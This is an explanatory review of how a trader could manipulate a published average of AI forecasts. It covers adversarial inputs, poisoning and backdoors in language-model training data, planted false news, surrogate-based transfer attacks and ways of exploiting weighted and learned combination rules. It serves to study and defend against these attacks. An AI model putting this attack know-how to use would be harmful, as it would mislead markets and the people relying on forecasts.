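# Can combining different AI models protect predictions from targeted manipulation?

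## What is being attacked, and how

A forecaster is a model that takes in information and puts out a number, a class or a probability, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, whether a web page is a fraud, or the chance that a central bank cuts its interest rate by June. A combination, or ensemble, is a rule that turns the outputs of several forecasters, called its members, into one. In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox-weighing competition came remarkably close to the animal's weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review the large literature that has grown since a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. They conclude that combining is often better than picking a single best model, and that a plain average with equal weights is hard to beat. Averaging works best when the members err on opposite sides of the truth, because their errors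 then cancel. Wang and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice, because members usually learn from overlapping information and use similar methods.

Unlike the accidental errors discussed above, the errors an attacker causes are deliberate and go in a chosen direction, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

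Suppose that five language models each estimate the probability that a central bank will cut its rate before the end of June. The models come from different families, meaning that no two share an architecture, a developer or a base model, so the combination is heterogeneous. A website publishes the average of the five estimates. Traders watch this figure, and one of them holds contracts that gain value when it rises. She profits if it rises before she sells, whether or not the bank cuts its rate.

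Real forecasting systems often combine several forecasts without mixing model families. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster pools ten search agents under a supervisor, and a system from xAI averages eight independent forecasts. In each run of the rebuilt versions, a single model made all the forecasts. Combining forecasts from one model reduces chance variation, but anything that fools the model in one forecast may well fool it in the others.

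### Three routes to the published figure

The trader could tamper with what the models receive when they forecast. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For a numerical forecasting model *f* and a series of past values *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* that brings *f*(*x* + *δ*) as close as possible to a target she chooses. She may change only a certain share of the time steps, and none by more than a set amount. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, ran this search against six large pretrained forecasting models and could flip a predicted trend, stretch it, make it drift or shift chosen segments of it.

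*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, Google's weather model, that changes less than 0.1% of its input measurements, which is comparable to tampering with one satellite. At the largest disturbance allowed, the attack raised the predicted wind speed at a chosen place by an average of 30.7 metres per second over twelve hours. In a replay of Hurricane Katrina, it moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes how false readings from a single electricity meter can bias a local forecast and lead to wrong decisions on the power market. Text is harder to manipulate because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and the altered sentence must keep its meaning.

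When all five models receive the same file or question, they all receive the attacker's altered input. But the attacker usually computes the alteration from one model's gradients, which show what small change to the input would change that model's output most. The other four models may or may not have the same weakness.

A second route is data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the data that models learn from. Language models train on text from the public web, so anyone with a website can try it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a backdoor, a set of documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although they made up only 0.00016%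 of the largest model's training text, while 100 were too few. The experiment did not test whether a similar number of documents could teach a model a subtler effect, such as adding twenty points to the probability of a rate cut. The trader would also have to act long before the question existed and, if she used a backdoor, get the trigger phrase in front of the model later.

The members can share this exposure even though each developer assembles its own training data, because the raw material overlaps. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that three corpora for training language models, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, all derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. What gets from the archive into a finished corpus depends on filtering. People who publish poisoning tools as a protest against AI disagree about whether the tools' output passes the filters. In the online threads that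 take a side, people assert that it does in 11 and expect the filters to catch it in 16. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.15% chance of inclusion for text that an attacker posts in public comments. Over an archive of this size, even that low rate can affect more documents than the whole Wikipedia portion of a modern training corpus, which is 0.067%.

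The remaining route is to plant evidence. Many forecasting systems search the news before they answer and give the results to the model. The trader writes a plausible report, say of a leaked memo from the central bank, and publishes it where the search will pick it up. Zhang and Stadie call her the weakest attacker that an open news archive allows. She knows the question and which way she wants to push the forecast, but she has no access to the model or its search tool and gets no feedback. Her article contains no hidden instructions to the model and no forecast of its own. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studies nearly the same attacker and adds that she may not know which model will read her article. Fake announcements moved prices before language models were involved. In 2021, a fraudulent press release about a partnership between Walmart and litecoin, a cryptocurrency,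 sent litecoin up about 30% before Walmart denied it.

An adversarial example, such as the altered weather data, exploits a quirk in how one model computes its forecast, and a meteorologist looking at the same numbers might never react to it. Planted evidence, such as the false article, can mislead any person or model that relies on news. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, showing the model a single false article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it. If all five members search the same archive, they are all exposed to the same article.

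### What the attacker knows, and what she aims at

A white-box attacker knows everything about a model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and at best can submit queries and see the answers. Some attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access can be realistic. Imgrund and colleagues assume it because the leading weather models are public, and they also calculate how long an attacker without it would need. A model that issues one forecast every twelve hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 queries, a low number for a black-box attack. A hosted language model can answer that many quickly, so response time hardly protects it.

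If one of the five models in a heterogeneous combination has downloadable parameters, the trader is a white-box attacker towards that model and a black-box attacker towards the other four. She can then use the open model as a surrogate, a model she controls and builds her attack on, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning it also works on models she cannot inspect. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as an established method in which the attacker trains a substitute model, computes the adversarial example on it and applies that example to the target model.

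An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs around it. This matters for judging any claim of safety because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the field has a history of defenses that looked sound against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defenses in a single study. When the combination is the defense, an adaptive attacker knows that there are five members and how the site merges them. An experiment in which the attacker is unaware of the other four therefore provides little evidence of how the combination would perform against an adaptive attacker.

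What an attacker knows about the models should be considered separately from what they are targeting. Some attackers target one model family, perhaps because it is the only one they can study or because it is also used in many other places. Others target the published prediction and manipulate individual models only to change it. The trader is in this second group, but she may still start with a single family if that is easiest. Planted evidence is harder to classify, because the person who plants it may not have any model in mind.

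Attacks on a combination of models can also be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector built from several models, each of which examined a different aspect of the page. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples from real attackers. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using an optimization procedure.

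### How to measure success

The experiments repeatedly use three measures, which can give conflicting results. The table applies them to the running example, with invented figures for an attack that reaches all five members.

| Member | Before | After | Crossed 0.5 upwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.35 | no |
| B | 0.31 | 0.58 | yes |
| C | 0.38 | 0.66 | yes |
| D | 0.44 | 0.71 | yes |
| E | 0.60 | 0.75 | already above |
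| Published average | 0.39 | 0.61 | yes |

Displacement is the distance a forecast moves in the attacker's direction. Lu and Zhang define it as the attacked probability minus the clean one, with the sign reversed if the attacker wants a lower figure. Here the published average moves by +0.22, and the trader is paid for that movement. The combination rule determines how much of a member's movement reaches the combined forecast. A median, for instance, limits the influence of one extreme member.

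The reversal rate, which some papers call the flip rate, is the share of forecasts initially opposed to the attacker's direction that moved to the attacker's side. Four members started below 0.5 and three of them rose above it, so the rate is 75%. Member E is not counted because its forecast was on the trader's side from the start. The rate is easy to compare across experiments, but it does not measure how far forecasts moved. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal, while a move from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, even though the trader would much prefer the larger move.

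Both measures need a baseline, since language models give somewhat different answers each time. When Lu and Zhang ran one forecaster twice with no attack, 12% of its forecasts crossed the line. In a similar check by Zhang and Stadie, 17% of the opposing stock forecasts reversed. A reversal rate of 15% under attack may therefore reflect only this ordinary variation. Lu and Zhang also ran a placebo test, adding five balanced articles on the same topic, to separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of having more to read. In some experiments the researchers gave the model the false article directly, and in others the system had to find it. The effect measured when the article is supplied is roughly an upper limit on the effect when the system has to find it.

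The third measure is the change in Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (coded 0 or 1). Lower scores are better. If the bank leaves its rate unchanged, the published figure's score worsens from 0.39² = 0.15 to 0.61² = 0.37. If the bank cuts, the score improves by the same amount, and the trader makes the same money in both cases.

In real data too, an attack can improve a forecaster's score. Only 15% of the questions in Lu and Zhang's sample had the answer yes, so five articles arguing for yes worsened one forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, while five arguing for no improved it to 0.217. On Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, the share of correct calls barely changed under attack, from 48% to 52%, but it fell from 50% to 15% where the false article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% where it happened to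 point the right way. The forecaster had become about as accurate as the attacker's guesses. Anyone who checks a combination of models only by its average score could miss such an attack entirely.

### Four ways for members to differ

Five different models can differ in several ways, including architecture, the design of the model itself. *Detect, Repair and Audit* covers three forecasters chosen for their different architectures: TimeGPT, pretrained on time series from many fields; TimesFM, which predicts a series piece by piece, as a language model predicts text; and TimeLLM, which adapts an existing language model to numbers.

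The combined models may differ in their training data, their developer, and the evidence they read when they forecast. A difference in developer covers everything a company does for itself, such as its filters and the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a product. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply the data for those later rounds and that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though the feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning the web.

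These differences often occur together, but knowing which company made a model settles only one of them. Two rival firms may sell models with similar architectures, trained on nearly the same web crawl. Zhang and Stadie tested five models from five providers, the same spread of developers as in the running case, and had them all search one shared archive. One could instead take five copies of a single model and give each its own collection of news. Both count as combinations of five, but there is no reason to assume that the same attack would defeat both.

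The question is therefore which kind of difference protects the published figure against each route of attack. For the website, this is partly a budget decision, since it could pay for a sixth model from a new company or buy a second news archive for the five it already has.

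## How the combination rule limits one corrupted member

Before paying for a sixth model or a second news archive, the website can change the rule that combines its five existing forecasts, which is free. Some rules remove most of the effect of an attack that reaches one member, but some of those do worse than a plain average once the attack reaches three members.

Suppose the five models give probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25 on a new question. The trader gains control of one of the two models that gave 0.20 and can make it return any number. Few real attackers have that much control, so the figures below are worst cases.

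### Five rules

The mean of the forecasts, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, is 0.18 here. If the trader moves her model from 0.20 to 0.99, the mean rises to 0.34. Each probability has a weight of 1/n, so one member can move the mean by at most 0.20 in a group of five and 0.05 in a group of twenty.

In a weighted mean, w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ with positive weights that add up to 1, a member can move the result by at most its own weight. The site is therefore most exposed to an attack on the member with the largest weight.

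The median is the middle forecast when all are sorted by size. It stays at 0.20 after the attack, whether the trader's model outputs 0.99 or 0.9999. This is partly luck, because two members happened to agree on 0.20. A trader who wanted a lower figure could push the 0.25 down to zero, and the median would fall to 0.15. With an odd number of members, one corrupted member can move the median at most to the next forecast in the order. That shift is small when the honest forecasts are close together, but it can be large when they fall into widely separated groups. If the forecasts were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.85, changing the 0.20 to 0.99 would raise the median from 0.20 to 0.80, but the mean only from 0.42 to 0.58.

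A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest forecasts and averages the rest. With k = 1, the attack raises it only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20. The rule discards the false 0.99, but the 0.25 is no longer the highest forecast, so it now counts towards the average. One corrupted member out of five can raise the trimmed mean by at most a third of the gap between the second-lowest and highest original forecasts. Here that limit is 0.03.

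The log-odds mean converts each probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages these and converts the average back into a probability. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that some theorists regard it as the correct rule when the members are well calibrated and judge independently. It is also the easiest of the five rules to attack. The clean forecasts give 0.17, but one corrupted member can raise this to 0.41 by answering 0.99, to 0.64 by answering 0.9999 and to 0.81 by answering 0.999999. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a step from 0.99 to 0.9999, which hardly changes the mean of the probabilities, doubles the member's log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2. If the website capped every forecast at 0.95 before averaging, one corrupted member could raise the result only to 0.33, but the cap would also limit an honest member that had good reason to answer 0.99.

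The next table extends the attack to two and three members. The trader corrupts the two models at 0.20 first, then the one at 0.25. The trimmed mean always drops the single highest and single lowest forecast.

| Corrupted members | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| One, at 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| One, at 0.9999 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
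| Two, at 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Three, at 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

With two corrupted members, the trimmed mean loses most of its advantage because it discards only one of the two false forecasts. The median rises to 0.25, the highest of the three honest forecasts, and can go no higher. With three corrupted members, the trader controls the middle forecast and can set the median to any value she wants. The mean now moves least of the four rules, since the two honest forecasts still lower it. A site that publishes a median therefore relies on no attack corrupting most of its members at once.

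### Breakdown points

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far. David Donoho and Peter Huber defined it for finite samples in 1983. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives it as 1/n for the mean and, for the median, as (n + 1)/2 rounded down and then divided by n. With five members, the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. For a trimmed mean that drops one forecast at each end, it is 2/5, by the formula in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*. Published figures can differ by one member because some authors instead report the largest share that a rule tolerates. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this convention, which gives the median of five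 a breakdown point of 2/5.

No sensible rule can tolerate corruption in much more than half of the members. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) states this limit for equivariant rules, which here means rules where adding the same amount to every forecast adds that amount to the result. The limit doesn't apply to a rule that always gives the same result. The website could prevent manipulation by publishing 0.5 on every question, but readers would learn nothing from it.

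These figures suit forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand, where one corrupted model can predict a billion megawatts and shift the mean enormously. A probability, however, must stay between 0 and 1. For bounded values like this, a rule can be said to break down when its result reaches the edge of the range, although *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions that statisticians have debated whether that should count. The choice matters here because it reverses the ranking of the rules.

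| Rule, with five members | Most that one member can add to a probability | Breakdown point, unlimited quantity | Breakdown point, probability pushed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| Weighted mean | the member's weight | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | a third of the distance from the second-lowest to the highest forecast | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Median | the step to the next forecast | 3/5 | 3/5 |
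| Log-odds mean | anything short of certainty | does not apply | 1/5 |

For probabilities, the most that one member can add to the published figure is more useful to the website than the breakdown point. The mean is the safest rule by the last column, because it reaches 1 only if all five members answer 1. But the trader can profit without pushing the published probability to 1, and a rise from 0.18 to 0.34 may be enough.

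### What forecasters mean by "robust"

Research on combining forecasts grew up around a different problem: how to get the smallest average error from members that nobody is attacking. Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, republished online in 2010 as *The Combination of Forecasts*, merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and used the past errors of each to set the weights. The merged set could have a lower mean squared error than either of the originals. If both forecasts are right on average and the variances of their errors stay constant, the best weight for the first is

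w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

and the other gets 1 − w. Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the two error variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how far the errors move together.

Suppose two forecasts have unrelated errors, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The first then gets a weight of 0.8, and the combination has an error variance of 0.8, lower than that of either forecast. If the errors instead have a covariance of 1, the weight on the weaker forecast drops to zero. If the covariance is 1.5, the weight is −0.25, so the rule subtracts part of the weaker forecast to cancel error that both share. For any number of forecasts, Wang and colleagues give the weights as w = Σ⁻¹1/(1′Σ⁻¹1), where Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones.

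In practice, weights of this kind often do no better than equal ones, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Clemen and Winkler (1986), who combined gross national product forecasts from four econometric models, cited earlier evidence that the simple average beat some more complicated schemes. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

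The most common explanation is estimation error. Nobody knows the true variances and covariances, so the forecaster has to estimate them from past errors, and the estimates are noisy. Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that when equal weights are the best ones, estimating the weights can only add error. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, separate two aims that need different amounts of data. With K members and T past forecasts, trying to match the best single member adds error that shrinks like log(K)/T, while trying to find the best mixture of members adds error closer to K·log(1 + T/K)/T. With five members and 100 past forecasts, the added error is about nine times larger for the best mixture, ignoring constants.

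Sudden changes can also make past errors a poor guide to future ones. Qian and colleagues add that analysts usually drop bad candidates before combining the rest, so those left are similar in quality and equal weights are nearly right. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to write about a simple average that did badly.

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the puzzle to how researchers test for it. They simulated cases in which the best weight was 0.25 and compared the estimated weights with equal ones. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the standard test detected the difference less than half the time. They trace this weakness to the usual practice of fitting the members first and the weights afterwards, and report that fitting them together removes the puzzle where that is feasible.

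None of these explanations involves an opponent, and neither does this literature's use of "robust". The word can mean that a rule does not depend on unreliable estimates, or that one extreme forecast does not distort its result. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (Wang, Kang and Li, 2022) uses it for a method whose accuracy varies little over time or between data series. A model could be robust in that sense for years and then give a false answer on the one question someone has paid to influence.

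The arithmetic limits on each rule still hold against an attacker, because they apply to any number a corrupted member might return. The accuracy of the simple average is not guaranteed in the same way, because the experiments that support it measured errors that nobody chose. Qian and colleagues doubt its robustness even without an attacker and show that its performance can change substantially when one poor or redundant forecast joins the pool. A corrupted member supplies a poor forecast on the targeted question. Equal weights do have one advantage against an attacker, because no member can earn a larger weight than the others.

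The optimal weights are no longer justified under attack, because the formula assumes that past error variances still apply and an attack is designed to break that assumption. Trimming can also rely too much on past performance. In the forecasting literature, it often means dropping the members with the worst records before combining the rest, which offers no protection if the attacker corrupts a member with a good record. A trimmed mean instead drops the most extreme current forecasts, regardless of the members' records.

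### Weights that an attacker can use

Suppose the website now weights each model in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. The best model, one of the two that answered 0.20 in the running example, has an error of 0.10, and the other four have errors of 0.20. The inverses are 10 for the best model and 5 for each of the others, so the best model gets 10/30, or a third of the weight, and each of the others gets a sixth. The weighted and plain means are both 0.18. If the trader moves the best model to 0.99, the weighted mean rises to 0.45, while the plain mean would rise to 0.34. If she instead moves the other model that answered 0.20, the weighted mean rises only to 0.31. An attacker can use the site's published track record to identify the model with the most weight.

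Inverse-error weighting also doesn't limit how much weight one model can get. If the best model's past error were 0.02, its weight would be 71%, and the combined prediction would mostly follow that model. An attacker who controls a model for a long time, perhaps because she runs it, could achieve such a low error by having it answer honestly on questions she doesn't care about. She could also attack the honest members on those questions to lower their weights. The website can limit both tactics by capping the weight of any one member, though this would make the combination somewhat less accurate if the best model really is that good.

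*Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and Poor, 2020) studies a simple case with two experts, who each predict 0 or 1 in every round. The system publishes the weighted average of their predictions. Once the outcome is known, it multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed factor below 1, then rescales the weights. The honest expert is right with probability μ. The malicious expert knows the outcome in advance and tries to move the published average as far from it as possible. If the malicious expert has to fix its sequence of truths and lies before the first round, it gains nothing in the long run, because the system's average error tends to 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate.

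A malicious expert that can react to events does more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, describe a strategy in which the malicious expert's weight alternates between two levels and it lies only at the higher one. Suppose an honest expert is right 80% of the time and the rule halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The malicious expert starts with half the total weight and lies until the honest expert is right, which reduces its share to a third. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its share to a half, and it lies again. By their formula, this raises the average error from 0.20 to about 0.23. They also prove that no strategy can raise it above 1 − μ², where μ is the honest expert's accuracy, which is 0.36 in this example.

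The remedy is to make each new mistake count for less as the record grows. Bayraktar and colleagues show that the long-run average error returns to 1 − μ if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number. This helps if the site's goal is a low average error over many years, but it does much less against the trader, who may need only one wrong forecast. The bound in the paper's proof allows about 12 units of extra error over 100 rounds, where one unit is the error from forecasting 1 for something that does not happen. An expert that still holds half the weight can also move any single published forecast by up to 0.50.

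### Fifteen language models and a learned rule

Learning the weights seems to help when the members are language models. Douven asked 15 of them, five small ones running locally and ten from cloud providers, for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models answered without searching the web. To compare the rules fairly, he tested them on the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's training cutoff, and trained the learned rules on the 160 older questions. One learned rule was a logistic regression, which adds up the 15 forecasts with fitted weights and converts the sum into a probability. The other was a small neural network.

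| Rule | Brier score on the 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds mean scored worse than the median. Both learned rules beat every individual model, but only the logistic regression beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from answering 0.5 to every question, and it did so by very little. Some of its gain probably came from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 0.5. That cannot explain all of it, because the learned rules were also better at ranking true statements above false ones, at which the mean did no better than chance. The logistic regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, but its large wins on some of them gave it a lower score overall. The neural network beat the mean on 62.

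Nine of the logistic regression's fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the combined figure. The size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy, but tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like everyone else's. Douven reads this as evidence that the rule exploits differences between the models' mistakes rather than just picking out the best forecasters. The study included no attacks, but with such weights the trader could raise the published figure by lowering the forecast from one of those nine models, which someone watching for inflated forecasts might miss.

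Douven also searched for a short formula that imitates the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and passes the difference through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). On the 94 later questions it scored 0.243, almost as well as the logistic regression, using two models instead of fifteen. Its output always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. But one corrupted model can easily move that output. If both models answer 0.20, the formula gives 0.50, and pushing Gemini Pro to 0.99 raises it to 0.69. The same push would add only 0.05 to the mean of all fifteen. The learned rule achieves its accuracy here by concentrating influence in a few members, which an attacker can exploit.

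The past records a rule learns from may also be wrong. If a question resolved before a model's training data ends, the model may have read the answer, which Douven calls training-cutoff contamination. On the first 208 questions, the average of the five local models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the average of the ten cloud models. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Inverse-error weights computed from the older questions would have rewarded models partly for remembering answers. Both of Douven's learned rules beat the mean despite training on such questions, though he leaves open whether their weights would stay the same with clean training data. For the website, a contaminated record could put the largest weight on a model that is no better than the rest at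 real forecasting. The trader would then gain extra influence by attacking that model, and the site would get no benefit from the extra weight.

### The best rule when some experts lie

Suppose the website knows that up to k of its n members may be corrupt, but not which ones. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) looked for the combination rule with the smallest worst-case regret. A rule's regret is the gap between its expected error and that of an ideal observer who knows which experts are honest and how their reports relate to the truth. In the paper's main model, each expert reports only "high" or "low". The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in ways the site does not know. The corrupt experts know the truth and everyone else's reports, and they can coordinate.

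When the error is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is the trimmed mean. The site removes k "high" reports and k "low" ones, then publishes the share of "high" among the rest. With five members and k = 1, three "high" reports give 2/3 and four give 1. The trimmed mean is best only up to a certain share of corrupt experts, which depends on how informative the honest ones are. If both outcomes are equally likely and honest experts are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%, which allows one corrupt member in five but not two. Above the limit, the site can do no better than publish the same forecast whatever the members report.

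The site also needs a good guess at k, because regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in that guess. Under squared error, which the Brier score uses, the best rule has a similar shape but stays further from 0 and 1. This rule also requires the site to know how common each outcome is and how accurate the honest experts are. Guo and Kong prove that without that knowledge, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 0.5, even if every expert is honest.

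Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers that shared one architecture, each trained on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The classifiers judged whether an image belonged to a given class, such as cats. Guo and Kong then added simulated adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The rule designed for squared error did best, with a majority vote close behind, while the plain average got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. When there were few adversaries and they answered at random, the plain average beat the robust rule, which was more cautious than necessary. Because Guo and Kong chose how many members were corrupt, the test doesn't measure how many a real attack would corrupt.

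The results are much worse when experts report probabilities, as the five language models do. Guo and Kong show that a single liar can then make every possible rule useless. For example, one expert might know the answer and report 1 or 0 accordingly, while the other honest experts know nothing and report 0.5. The liar reports the opposite of the informed expert. Whatever the truth is, the site receives one 1, one 0 and 0.5 from everyone else, so it can do no better than answer 0.5.

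Five language models that learned from much the same text will rarely differ so sharply in what they know, but a milder version of the problem could occur. For example, one model might find the central bank's genuine announcement and answer 0.97, while the other four miss it and stay near 0.20. The median would be about 0.20, just as it would if the trader had caused the 0.97. No rule that uses only the five numbers can distinguish the two cases.

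## Whether an attack on one architecture works on another

The median of five models' predictions fails once an attack corrupts three of them, so the value of using different models depends on how many of them an attack built on one can fool. Researchers have measured this transfer mostly on image classifiers and much less on models that forecast numbers.

### How an attacker computes the alteration

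A model's gradient lists how much its error would grow or shrink if each input number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which dates from 2014, uses only the plus and minus signs in that list:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f(x) is the forecast, y is the correct value, L measures the error and ε is the most that any one input may change. The attacker moves each input in whichever direction would increase the error. If she wants a particular forecast, she replaces y with her target and reverses the direction of each change.

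*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes the main later methods, which search more thoroughly. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each and keeping the total change within ε. Projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. The momentum method keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, and its designers introduced it to make attacks transfer better.

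Two simple models illustrate what transfer depends on. Both forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from three inputs. Model A multiplies the inputs by 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and adds the results, while model B uses 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. The gradient of each forecast is the model's list of weights. To raise A's forecast, an attacker who can change each input by one unit raises the first and third inputs and lowers the second. To raise B's forecast, she raises the first and lowers the other two.

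| Attack built on | Change in A | Change in B | Change in their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

The models disagree only about the third input, which has a large effect on B's prediction and little effect on A's. As a result, an attack built on A keeps only a fifth of its effect when used on B, while an attack built on B keeps three quarters of its effect when used on A. The attack built on B also moves the mean of the two predictions more, although A is the easier model to move. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one example to the next, so for an attack to transfer, the two models have to agree near the example under attack.

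### Why two models may share a weakness

According to *GENADA* (2026), which describes a generator of transferable attacks on time-series classifiers, models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions, and an attack works better the more closely the surrogate's and target's errors rise and fall together. One explanation for the similar gradients is that the models learn the same predictive features. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the answer in the training data. Training on similar data could lead two models to use the same patterns, even if their architectures differ.

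An older explanation for transfer is that different models place the boundaries between classes in nearly the same location, so a change to an input that crosses one model's boundary also crosses the other's. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) reviews this idea and the objection that attacks often transfer much better in one direction than in the other. The distance between two boundaries is the same in both directions, so closeness alone cannot explain the difference. The two electricity models show one way this difference can arise.

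Ravikumar and colleagues also tested which of the defender's choices change the transfer rate. Retraining the same network from different random starting values gave almost no protection. Of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled one copy of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, 90% fooled another copy. The share rose to 98% when both copies were trained with Adam, an optimizer (a procedure that adjusts the weights during training). For VGG11, an older convolutional network, the share was 59%, and 52% with Adam. Using different architectures lowered the transfer rate, as did rounding the input values more coarsely.

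The kind of attack made an even larger difference. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a very small change that fools the surrogate, and in its basic form only 4% of its images fooled a second ResNet18. When the researchers set it to fool the surrogate with high confidence, 83% did, but the changes to the images were more than five times as large. Low transfer may therefore mean only that the attack was just strong enough to fool the surrogate. A trader who expects to attack unseen models would keep strengthening her attack well after the surrogate first gives the wrong answer.

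### Eight image classifiers

The most detailed comparison between architectures is now five years old. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, define the transfer rate from model i to model j as

t(i→j) = (1/m) · Σₖ 1[Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

The formula uses m images that both models classify correctly. Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ) is image k after an attack built on model i, and Cⱼ is the label that model j gives it. The bracket is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so t is the share of attacked images that model j mislabels.

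Ravikumar and colleagues instead divide by the number of images that fooled the source model. The two measures agree when an attack always fools its source, but they can differ a lot when it doesn't. In one VGG11 test, about 3,300 images fooled the source, and about 1,700 of these also fooled the target. That is roughly half by their measure, but only about 20% of the roughly 8,300 images that both models had classified correctly.

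Mahmood and colleagues compared three model families on CIFAR-10. Vision transformers (ViT) cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. ResNets are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. Big Transfer models (BiT) are also convolutional but, like the transformers, were first trained on a very large image collection and then adapted to the task. For each pair of models, the researchers used 1,000 images, tried three gradient attacks and kept the highest transfer rate. No pixel value could change by more than about 3% of its range.

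The table gives results for five of the eight models. Each row is the model the attack was built on and each column is the model it was tried on. Where the two are the same, the attack was built on a separately trained copy.

| Built on ↓ / tried on → | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 95.8% | 75.5% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 18.6% |
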